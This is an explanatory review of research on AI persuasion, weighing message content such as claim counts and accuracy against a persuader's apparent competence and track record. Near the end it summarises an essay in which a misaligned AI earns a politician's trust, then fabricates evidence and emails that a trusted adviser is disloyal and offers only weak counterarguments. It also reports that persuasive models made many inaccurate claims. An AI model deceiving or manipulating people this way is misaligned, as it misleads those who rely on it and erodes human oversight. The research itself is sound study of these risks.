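# AI persuasion: how much depends on the message and how much on the persuader's apparent success

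## What is being compared, and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system to change what people believe, favour or do, today mostly through text conversation. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and political campaigns reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that the leading systems shifted opinions further than championship debaters did, though the reason is harder to establish.

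Suppose a chatbot argues for a congestion charge to two people, using the same words with each. One is using the chatbot for the first time. The other has used it for a year, during which it found a mistake in her tax return, identified the fault in her boiler and gave her sound advice against a car loan. Both rate their support for the charge from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The new user's support rises by 5 points and the regular user's by 12. Since the argument was the same, something else must explain the 7-point difference. The most obvious explanation is the year of good advice, but people who stay with a chatbot for a year may have been readier to agree with it from the start, and those who got bad advice have probably left.

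One view of such cases is that good arguments move almost anyone and a reputation adds little. Another is that people follow a persuader who has visibly done well, and examine the arguments afterwards if at all. A more sceptical view gives most weight to reach, meaning how many people in the intended audience see a message and attend to it. Nearly all the experiments resemble the newcomer's morning. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders and listeners were strangers, and that AI's advantage may not hold against a human the audience already knows and trusts.

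### Content, success, honesty and liking

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as intentional, non-coercive influence through symbols, usually words. It divides the features of a message into content, structure and style. Message content here means the claims, evidence and arguments that a persuader puts forward, regardless of who the audience thinks the speaker is. One rough measure of it is the claim count, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation.

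Apparent success covers the visible signs that a persuader does well. The most direct sign is a track record, such as the past answers or advice that the regular user was able to check. A track record contributes to perceived competence, which is how able and knowledgeable the listener thinks the persuader is, rightly or wrongly. A job title and a fluent paragraph also contribute to it, even though nobody has checked them. Prestige is a less direct sign because the listener infers it from how other people treat the persuader. For example, a new nurse who notices which doctor the others consult can infer that doctor's standing without seeing any patients recover. Researchers who study cultural learning use a related term, success-biased copying, for the habit of imitating people who do well.

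A campaign can also look as if it is winning. Crowds, polls and approving comments suggest that a position is gaining ground, whatever the merits of the person arguing for it. Fake accounts and fake approval make it easy to create false popularity.

Honesty is separate from all of this. A weather forecaster can be honest and still be wrong most of the time, while a swindler who pays the first year's returns on schedule has built an excellent track record in order to deceive. Source credibility combines perceived competence with perceived honesty and lack of bias. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes it similarly, as the impression that a source is knowledgeable and free from personal interests.

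Likeability is a separate trait, since a neighbour can be good company and know nothing about tax. Chaiken (1980) varied likeability and the number of arguments independently, and found that a likeable communicator persuaded people who had little at stake in the issue. If a warm, chatty assistant persuades more than a curt one, that is evidence about the effect of likeability and doesn't support the idea that people follow success.

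### How a persuasion experiment works

Comparing the two chatbot users cannot settle the question, because they differ in more than their history with it. Experiments address this by randomly assigning people to persuaders. The groups then start out alike in temperament, politics and fondness for machines, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this method with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants first rated their agreement with statements of a political opinion from 0 to 100. Most then talked for two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for a set position, and everyone rated the same statements again. The persuasive effect is the average final rating among people who talked with the persuading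 model, minus the average final rating in a control group that did not. The initial ratings make this estimate more precise because a person's first answer predicts much of the second.

An invented example shows why the control group matters. Both groups start at an average of 45. The group that met the persuader finishes at 58, and the control group rises to 48, perhaps because answering a question twice makes people reconsider it. The persuasive effect is 58 minus 48, or 10 percentage points. Without the control group, a researcher would have reported 13 points.

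What an experiment measures also depends on what its control group does. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had the control group chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, so that any effect of chatting for a quarter of an hour would cancel out. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), the control group talked to the same persuasive chatbot as the other participants, but without a label identifying it as AI. The control group's support for the policy rose by 12.6 points from before the chat to after it. Because both groups underwent this persuasion, the comparison between them measures only the effect of the label.

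Percentage points are easy to confuse with percentages. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models instructed to supply facts and evidence had an effect of 10.60 points, against 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. That advantage can be reported as a little over 2 points or as 27 percent. An average also doesn't show how many people moved, since an effect of 10 points could come from everybody shifting slightly or from a minority changing sides. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues gives some idea of how many changed sides. Of the participants who at first opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, against 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of human persuaders.

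Attitude ratings are a limited measure of persuasion because they may not predict behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared different models and strategies and found no correlation between how much they changed attitudes and how much they changed behaviour, such as signing a petition. Other researchers ask people to judge the messages, which is even less direct evidence that anyone changed their mind. In *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*, Lim and Schmälzle (2024) had 142 young adults rate how much each of 30 short texts put them off vaping and rank the texts from best to worst. A high ranking doesn't show that a text changed anyone's habits.

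Results also depend on when persuasion is measured. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, found that most studies measured it straight after exposure and that long follow-ups were rare. Those that exist show that the effect shrinks over time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with one model remained a month later. In the 2026 study, the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Even a ten-month follow-up measures only how long the effect of a single conversation lasts, so it cannot show what ten months of regular and mostly good advice would have added.

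### Three designs that separate the message from the speaker

The simplest way to measure the effect of content is to vary it while keeping the speaker the same. The 2025 experiments did this by randomly assigning each conversation to one of eight strategies, including storytelling, moral appeals and supplying information. However, it is hard to change only the arguments. Marusich and colleagues asked a model for explanations at several levels of persuasiveness, and those at the most persuasive level also contained exaggerated and manipulative language. Better arguments can also make the speaker seem cleverer, so changing the content can change perceived competence too.

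In a label experiment, the researcher instead keeps the persuader the same and changes only what people are told about its identity. Goel had every participant talk to the same model, ChatGPT-4o, for five rounds or five minutes, and told some that their partner was a human expert, some that it was ChatGPT and some that it was a layperson. If the groups end up with different views, beliefs about the speaker must have started the difference. Live conversation makes the result a little harder to interpret, because someone who expects a professor may ask harder questions and so get different answers. A fixed text avoids this problem. People also have to notice the label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 97.8 percent of the people who saw the AI label could recall it afterwards, so inattention cannot explain their reactions.

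A label asserts that an adviser is competent without giving people a chance to check. To study a track record, researchers have to let people watch an adviser be right or wrong over a series of tasks. Participants in an experiment by Marusich and colleagues could observe such a record, because they made 20 decisions, each with an AI prediction, and learned after each one whether their own choice had been correct. Most finished within 20 minutes, so they had much less experience with the AI than someone who has used one for a year.

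The most informative design pairs every message with every stated speaker. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) presented texts with and without logical fallacies as written by a human, an AI, a human with AI help or an AI with human help, or named no author. Lim and Schmälzle used only true labels, which avoided deceiving participants but meant that none of them saw a human's text labelled as AI. In their labelled group, a preference for the human texts could therefore come from the texts or from the labels, and only comparison with an unlabelled group helps to separate the two.

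### A two-by-two example

Take an invented experiment with a weak and a strong message, each attributed to a layperson or to an expert. These are the persuasive effects against a control group, in percentage points:

| | Lay speaker | Expert speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Weak message | 2 | 4 |
| Strong message | 8 | 14 |

With a lay speaker, the strong message adds 6 points to what the weak one achieves (8 minus 2). With an expert it adds 10 (14 minus 4). The expert adds 2 points to the weak message and 6 to the strong one. Either way of subtracting leaves a difference of 4, which statisticians call the interaction: the extra effect that appears only when a strong message and an expert speaker come together. Let *m* be 1 for the strong message and 0 for the weak one, and let *s* be 1 for the expert and 0 for the layperson. The whole table is then

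effect = 2 + 6*m* + 2*s* + 4*ms*.

The share of the improvement due to content depends on which factor the analyst changes first. The best combination beats the worst by 12 points. If the analyst starts from the worst combination and improves the message first, content contributes 6 of the 12 points, or half. If the analyst brings in the expert first, content contributes 10, or 83 percent. Both calculations are correct. They differ because 4 of the points require both factors at once, and each calculation credits those points to the factor changed last. Averaging the two orders gives content two thirds, but this is a convention for splitting the 4 points and adds no information about the listeners.

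The share also depends on how widely each factor varied. Suppose the experimenters had replaced the weak message with one halfway to the strong message in its effects. By the same formula, this middling message would move people 5 points from a lay speaker and 9 from an expert. Switching to the strong message would then add only 3 points for a lay speaker or 5 for an expert, while switching to the expert would add 4 points with the middling message or 6 with the strong one. Content's share of the total gain would fall to between 33 and 56 percent. A study that had found content dominant could now report the opposite, even though listeners respond as before and only the weaker message has changed.

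This problem affects real experiments. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) crossed strong and weak arguments with expert and inexpert sources. On an 11-point scale, listeners rated the strong arguments at 8.9 and the weak ones at 4.5, and the expert's qualifications at 6.8 and the non-expert's at 5.7. The ratings thus differed four times as much between arguments as between speakers, which would partly account for a larger overall effect of arguments. Similarly, in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, but 75 percent among models that commercial developers had already refined for use. These percentages describe the conditions tested and may not hold for others.

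A narrower question does have an answer: how much would a given message's effect on a given audience change if a different speaker delivered it?

### Older research on sources and arguments

Psychologists studied how a message's source affects persuasion long before chatbots existed. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students identical articles under different names. One article, on whether an atomic submarine was feasible, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 percent of the students considered trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1 percent did. Across four such topics, the net share of cases in which opinion moved towards the article was 23.0 percent with trusted sources and 6.6 percent with distrusted ones, although the students learned about equally many facts from both.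 Four weeks later the source no longer made a difference, according to Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*; people apparently remembered the content but not who supplied it. The sources differed enormously, and mainly in trustworthiness, so the experiment provides less evidence about competence. Hovland's group at Yale later organised the subject around who says what to whom, a scheme that eCampusOntario still teaches, and later researchers added attractiveness and similarity to the source characteristics that matter. The sources in all this work were human or had human authors, and Lim and Schmälzle consider it unclear how far the findings extend to AI.

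By the late 1970s there was good evidence that both arguments and their sources change minds. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that each does so under different conditions. Their theory, the elaboration likelihood model, is named for the likelihood that a person will elaborate on a message, or think through its arguments. People who are able and motivated to do so take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, and strong arguments persuade them but weak ones do not. Nobody can think through every message. People who lack the time, knowledge or interest take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as the speaker's expertise, to choose a position without much thought about the issue.

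Petty and colleagues tested this idea in their 1981 experiment by playing 145 University of Missouri students a recorded case for a compulsory exam before graduation. Half of the students believed the exam might be introduced the following year, when they would have to take it, and half believed it was ten years away. The recording contained eight arguments, either strong or weak, and supposedly came from a report by either a national commission led by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school. The quality of the arguments mattered most to students who faced the exam themselves, while the source mattered most to the others. The expert source won significantly more agreement than the high school class only among students who did not face the exam. For the regular user of the chatbot, the model predicts that her year of good advice will influence her most on questions she cares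 little about or cannot follow, and least on questions where she has a stake and time to think.

Arguments and cues are harder to separate than the two routes suggest. In the same experiment, students who heard strong arguments rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6, against 4.9 for those who heard weak ones. Strong arguments raised perceived competence more than attributing the message to a Princeton professor did. The number of arguments is also ambiguous. Chaiken had found that people with a stake in an issue were more persuaded by six arguments than by two. Petty and colleagues objected that listeners can notice that a list is long without weighing the arguments on it, so they held the number at eight. The same objection applies to chatbots, which make far more claims than human persuaders do. Hackenburg and colleagues report that they cannot tell from their data whether each further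 claim adds a little persuasion, whether a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular listener, or whether people take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case.

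## The case that message content does the work

Many of the researchers behind the largest experiments on AI persuasion think that chatbots persuade by supplying information. They think a chatbot changes minds because it can give a listener more relevant claims than a human can, and do it faster. David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author of two of the main studies, described one result in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*: "The more factual claims the model made, the more persuasive it was."

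In this explanation, the speaker's identity hardly matters. The argument for the congestion charge would have moved the new user because it contained facts about traffic or bus fares that she had not considered, and the same facts from a stranger would have moved her just as much. The regular user's extra 7 points would then have little to do with her year of good advice. If this view is right, a model should persuade more when it uses more facts and less when it uses none, and humans should persuade as well as AI when both supply information at the same rate.

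### What makes a model more persuasive

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* presents chatbots as an exception to the common view that listing facts is a poor way to change minds. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight instructions in 2025, and the instruction to supply facts and evidence did best, with a gain of 2.29 points over the plain instruction to be persuasive. The next best gained 1.37. Two well-regarded techniques did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences and listens without judging.

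Instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce more persuasion. The correlation averaged 0.76 out of a maximum of 1, though the true figure could lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasive effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims in an average conversation when told to use information, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

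The same experiments tested several other ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o by OpenAI | 3.50 |
| Picking the most promising of many replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Picking the most promising of many replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
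| Information about the listener | 0.43 |
| Training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |

Post-training is the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable product. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o, apparently equal in size, about seven months apart, and the later one was 3.50 points more persuasive. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which outsiders believe are considerably larger.

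The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's view. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the most promising one to send. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, and made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

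Personalization had much less effect than many people had feared. The researchers told the model what the listener thought and why, and they trained it on details such as age and party, but neither approach ever added more than 1 point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that messages tailored to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. These results suggest that a good set of facts works on most people, which fits the content view better than the idea that a chatbot succeeds by finding the one argument that will sway each listener.

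Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the methods that worked did so largely by increasing the number of claims. Their figures support this unevenly. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training would have an effect of 15.9 points, against an average of 9.4, and would make 22.1 claims per conversation instead of 5.6. At 0.30 points a claim, the extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points. But having a second model pick among replies raised the claim count of the open models by only 1.15, which at the same rate would account for about a third of a point of the 2.32-point gain. The first few claims in a conversation may persuade more than later ones, which would narrow the gap. Even so, the second model probably also chose replies that were better in ways that a claim count doesn't measure, such as a more relevant example or a direct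 answer to an objection. Those are also features of content, so the result is stronger evidence against the claim count as a complete measure than against the view that content does the work.

Findings also differ on what conversation adds. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the figure was 52 percent. A conversation has room for more claims and lets the model answer objections. But Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction.

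### Persuasion and accuracy

The "facts" in these messages were checkable claims, and some were false. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 percent of the claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate, using an AI model with web search that agreed closely with professional fact-checkers on a sample. Accuracy fell under most of the conditions that raised persuasion. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to use information cut its share of accurate claims from 78 percent to 62 percent, and in one experiment the same instruction cut GPT-4.5's share from 70 percent to 56 percent. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was also about 13 percentage points lower than the older version's. In the most persuasive combination, nearly 30 percent of claims were inaccurate.

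Rand argues in Scientific American that a model instructed to keep supplying evidence eventually runs out of accurate evidence and starts inventing it. If so, the false claims are a by-product of making many claims and don't themselves add to persuasion. One condition in the 2025 experiments tested this by telling Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to use fabricated information. The model became no more persuasive, and if anything slightly less, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The full set of conditions provides better support, since conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

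Persuasion and accuracy do not always conflict. Training the open models on persuasive conversations made their claims almost 5 points more accurate without reliably changing their persuasiveness. Still, if invented claims persuade about as well as true ones, people are responding to the evidence a speaker appears to have, which makes the content view less reassuring. Adina Roskies, a philosopher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Scientific American that she was encouraged that evidence persuades people more than emotion or group loyalty does, but worried that apparent facts sway them whether or not they are true.

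### Taking the facts away

Counting claims shows only that persuasion and information are correlated. A stronger test is to stop the AI from using facts and measure how persuasive it still is.

Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues published experiments conducted around several elections in *Nature* in 2025. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the favoured candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. By comparison, it puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The models were more persuasive when they discussed policy rather than personality, and when they gave specific evidence or examples.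 Among 27 rhetorical strategies, supplying factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect did not depend on hiding that aim.

One weakness in the comparison of strategies is that the models chose them during the conversation, so a model may have offered more evidence to people who were already asking interested questions. Preventing the model from using evidence avoids this problem, and Scientific American reports that bots that did not back up their arguments with evidence were less persuasive. This result could also have another explanation, because a speaker who cannot cite any figures will probably sound less competent.

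The size of the effect also depended on the subject. When the same team tested conversations in Massachusetts about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits. Most Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and Harris by late 2024, but few can have known much about the measure, so a chatbot had more to tell them. People who knew the least about politics were also the easiest to persuade. The content view explains this easily, since new information should matter most to people who have the least. But Petty and Cacioppo's theory also explains it, because people who know little about an issue are the ones who rely on cues about the speaker.

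Conspiracy theories are a harder case because many people assume that believers are immune to evidence. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that dialogues with an AI reduced such beliefs, in a study with a follow-up two months later. Hackenburg and colleagues cite that work as having identified supplying information as a highly effective strategy. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) reported in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the reduction also occurred when people took the AI for a human. Costello and colleagues have since reported that language models can talk people into conspiracy beliefs too, so the dialogues can work without the AI arguing for the truth.

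### Giving AI a human's speed

If AI persuades better than people because it writes more and faster, it should lose that advantage when it has to write as slowly and briefly as they do. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 2026, after first showing that AI had an advantage. Their human persuaders included 132 ordinary people recruited online, 87 winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The humans could research the issues beforehand and compete for bonuses of up to £1,000.

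AI was still more persuasive than either group of humans. Across the first two studies, its average effect was 13.9 points relative to the control group. The elite debaters finished 6.0 points behind AI in their study, and the canvassers finished 5.9 points behind in theirs. The researchers then gave a group of debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The coached debaters still trailed AI by 4.1 points.

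Next the researchers made the AI send shorter messages more slowly. Normally its messages averaged 294 words and arrived after a delay of less than a second. The constrained version averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds, close to the 54 words and 95 seconds of the debaters in the first study. The models kept missing the word limit, so the researchers adjusted the target daily to get the right overall average. The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the normal one, which put it level with the coached debaters. It also made fewer claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37.

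The slower AI differed from the normal one in several ways. Listeners waited a minute and a half for each reply, which may have bored them. The wait also gave them time to think of counterarguments, which a rapid stream of long messages may not. To see which of these differences mattered, the researchers looked at how listeners rated their partner. Ratings of argument strength and of how much the listener had learned both fell by nearly 12 points. Enjoyment and the feeling of being understood fell by about half as much, while the slower AI seemed more human. The drop was therefore largest where the content view would predict it, although a bored listener might also rate the arguments lower. Testing an AI that wrote short, quick messages, or long, slow ones, would help separate the effects of volume from those of speed.

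The number of claims also accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders (R² = 0.89), and it predicted about equally well among the human groups alone. Once Hackenburg and colleagues took it into account, the remaining difference between humans and AI was only about a point in either direction, depending on which groups they included, and could have been due to chance. Each additional claim adds less as claims accumulate. Cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 reduced its effect by about 0.17 points per claim, compared with the 0.30 points per claim that the same researchers estimated in 2025, when conversations contained far fewer claims.

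In 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or attentive listening than on information. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which the persuader relied more on information, and they were 6.0 points less persuasive than the AI conversations.

Neither an expert label nor a track record can explain these results, because nobody told the listeners whether they were talking to a human or a machine, and every persuader began as a stranger. Since no persuader had a track record, AI's lead over the debaters doesn't show that content would outweigh a year of good advice.

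### Studies in which AI had no lead

Earlier comparisons found AI and human persuaders about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a negligible average difference of 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour. Results varied considerably between studies.

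The content view offers a plausible reason. In seven of the 12 comparisons, people read a single message of fixed length, so AI could not supply more information than the human writer did. After accounting for the type of model and the topic, Hölbling and colleagues found that AI did about half a standard deviation worse, relative to humans, in these one-message studies than in conversations. They rightly warn against relying on that figure, since they estimated the influence of several factors from only 12 results. The studies also used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all older than those in the 2026 experiments.

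*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment with 5,267 people in which a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet argued with some participants about immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage, while others watched a campaign advertisement lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The two were equally persuasive. This result is harder to explain by the number of claims alone, because a chatbot can surely fit more of them into a conversation than an advertiser can fit into a short video. The video may make up for having less information with faces, voices and music, or people may already have known most of what the chatbot told them about such familiar issues. In either case, supplying many claims is one effective method of persuasion among others.

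AI-written text is not automatically persuasive either. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read texts on ten divisive questions, such as whether to keep the penny. GPT-4's texts moved opinions no further than a neutral text did, even though they were tailored to each reader. Training a small model on persuasive arguments increased its effect on opinions by 0.30 standard deviations. This differs from the 2025 finding that training on persuasive conversations achieved little, but the two studies used different training data, models and formats.

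### Does a long list make the speaker look competent?

A listener who receives 37 claims in a quarter of an hour cannot realistically check them. She may conclude that anyone who can produce so many must know the subject, and accept the recommendation for that reason. The number of claims would then predict persuasion very well even though no single claim had convinced her. This is the most serious objection to the content view, because it is consistent with all the results so far but explains them by perceived competence.

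Hackenburg and colleagues concede they cannot rule out that people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A strong case is not the same as a competent speaker, but listeners easily infer one from the other, as the students Petty and colleagues studied did.

Some of the evidence seems at first to favour the objection. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims (R² of 0.75 versus 0.89). Listeners also showed almost no ability to detect falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, and listeners felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. These results look like what would happen if people were impressed by the number of claims and paid little attention to anything else.

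But someone who weighs every claim carefully will also respond to false ones if she can't tell that they are false. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells her that a congestion charge cut a city's asthma admissions by a fifth. She may think hard about the figure, decide that children's health matters more to her than the cost of driving, and change her mind. The content of the claim would then have persuaded her, even though it was false. Poor detection of falsehood is therefore compatible with both explanations. With only 13 groups to compare, the difference between 0.89 and 0.75 is also less precise than it looks.

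Another finding counts somewhat against the objection. When Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of words and the number of claims into the same analysis, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. If people were merely impressed by long messages, the number of words should have predicted persuasion just as well, so length alone is an unlikely explanation. But a message dense with facts, whatever its length, could still create an impression of expertise.

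Sounding confident is another common way to seem competent. An earlier study, in which AI and paid humans tried to influence people's answers to quiz questions, attributed part of AI's advantage to emphatic wording. In the 2026 experiments, AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and also fewer hedges such as "perhaps". Adjusting for these differences did not reduce its lead. So AI's success in these experiments did not come from sounding sure of itself, though it could still have come from sounding well informed.

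How long the effect lasted may be more informative. In Petty and Cacioppo's theory, opinions people adopt because of a cue fade faster than opinions they have thought through. If AI had persuaded people by impressing them and humans had persuaded them by argument, AI's effect should have faded sooner. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people from the first three studies for their opinions again, a median of ten months after the conversation, and received 2,782 replies. AI's effect had fallen to 14 percent of its original size, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen to 5 percent, from 7.3 points to 0.4.

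This is mild evidence for the content explanation. After ten months, the human persuaders' effect was too small to distinguish from zero, so the researchers cannot say precisely whose effect faded faster. They also had not registered the follow-up in advance. The human persuaders may also have relied on cues as much as the AI did.

Both explanations start with what the AI wrote, but they differ on whether its influence could extend to other subjects. If each claim persuades on its own, a chatbot that argues well for a congestion charge changes opinions only about the congestion charge. If the claims persuade by making the chatbot look competent, people may also trust it more on the next subject, where its arguments might be much weaker.

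### An experiment to separate the two explanations

That difference suggests a test in which a researcher gives the AI a chance to look knowledgeable without saying anything that supports its conclusion, then checks whether it becomes more persuasive.

Each participant would first chat with the AI for a few minutes about roads and traffic. For half of them, the AI would supply many accurate facts that have no bearing on the congestion charge, such as how engineers time traffic lights or why roundabouts replaced many junctions. For the other half, the chat would be just as long and friendly but contain few facts. Participants would then rate how knowledgeable the AI seemed, to check whether the facts had raised its perceived competence. The AI would then argue for the charge using either 12 or 37 relevant claims, at the same speed and in roughly the same number of words.

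These are invented results, in points of persuasive effect, to show what each explanation would predict:

| Traffic facts beforehand | Claims about the charge | If claims persuade directly | If claims persuade through competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Many | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| Few | 37 | 13 | 13 |
| Many | 37 | 13 | 14 |

The important comparison is between the first two rows, where the AI makes the same 12 claims about the charge. If the traffic facts raise its effect from 9 points to 13, seeming competent can produce persuasion that the content view attributes to claims. If the effect stays at 9 even though participants now consider the AI more knowledgeable, that would be strong evidence against the objection. The last row is included because an AI that already seems very competent may have little more to gain.

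A result between these extremes, such as 11 points, would mean that both explanations are partly right. The experiment would be practical to run, since a study about the size of the 2026 one could detect a gap of 4 points. That study had roughly 1,000 conversations with each type of persuader, enough to measure differences to within about 1.6 points. Some participants might resent a lecture on roundabouts, so the researcher would need to check that the two opening chats were equally enjoyable. Because it would take place in one sitting, the experiment would measure a first impression of competence, not trust earned over months.

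### Opinions and actions

The evidence that persuasion depends on content is much stronger for what people say they think than for what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had models talk to 14,779 British adults about eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Talking with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

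In the first study, instructing the model to supply information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, as expected, against 0.07 for other instructions. But it made no difference to signing, which rose by about 12 points with the instruction and 13 without it. In the second study, supplying information was the least effective of eight strategies for collecting signatures, at 16.2 points. The most effective, at 23.7, let the model combine all the others, which included helping people plan exactly how they would act and asking for a small commitment before a larger one. How much people felt they had learned was closely related to how far their opinions moved but unrelated to whether they signed.

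Information still left people much more likely to sign than a chat about a neutral topic did, but the experiments found no extra benefit from it. A likely reason is that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who already had. Someone who has long opposed nuclear weapons doesn't need another reason to oppose them, but may need a prompt to sign.

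In the 2026 study, AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had collected more than £800,000 for Save the Children over seven years, and participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. Those facts may explain its advantage, as the content view would predict, but the researchers did not test a version with fewer facts. When they asked people about the conversation, the AI's largest advantages over the canvassers were in helping them plan how to give and in building up their commitment. Four and a half months later, when the same people received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect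 on how much they gave.

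## The case that the persuader's record does the work

After a year of good advice from the chatbot, the regular user may be inclined to agree with it about the congestion charge before she reads its reasons. An adviser that was right about everything she could check is probably right about this too, and examining the evidence on traffic would take her an evening. If this trust explains her extra 7 points, the chatbot could have moved her with a much weaker argument.

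Two kinds of work support this view. Some people who worry about very capable AI argue that its greatest persuasive advantage will be the trust it earns by being useful, but they have measured little. Researchers in cultural evolution, who study how knowledge passes between people, have run experiments on whom people copy. The participants in these experiments copied other people, not machines.

### The politician and the adviser

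The fullest version of the argument about AI is a January 2026 essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The essay assumes systems that outperform people at every remote job, aim to convince people of particular falsehoods, and face no special precautions. In its main example, a busy politician has strong reasons to trust the AI. The essay argues that most people wrongly picture the danger as a salesman working on a reluctant customer.

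The argument's first premise is that the AI is usually right and useful. The AI gives the politician a long run of good advice, some of it surprising, across many subjects, and it doesn't need to deceive anyone to do this.

The next premise is that politicians who ignore the AI end up worse off. In the example, the AI raises concerns about an infrastructure bill and the politician dismisses them. The state then spends $40 million on emergency repairs, the politician's approval rating collapses, and the AI spends hours helping to limit the damage. The essay adds that politicians who stop to question everything will lose ground to rivals who don't, much as a company slows down when it puts more constraints on its employees.

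The politician therefore comes to defer. Checking takes time, and it has usually confirmed what the AI said.

The AI then falsely reports that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining the politician, and the claim looks like all its true ones. Over the next month, the chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been at work, a think tank publishes graphs showing that his foreign policy advice was poor, and constituents send emails demanding action on an issue the adviser said to ignore. The AI has fabricated the report and some of the emails. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments it can find. The politician may remember times when the AI was wrong, but still turns to it for hard decisions because it has proved more capable than any other adviser.

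The essay's conclusion is more modest than its title suggests. Its author expects such an AI to convince most people of slightly outlandish things, such as that a trusted colleague is disloyal, but not that 1 + 1 = 3.

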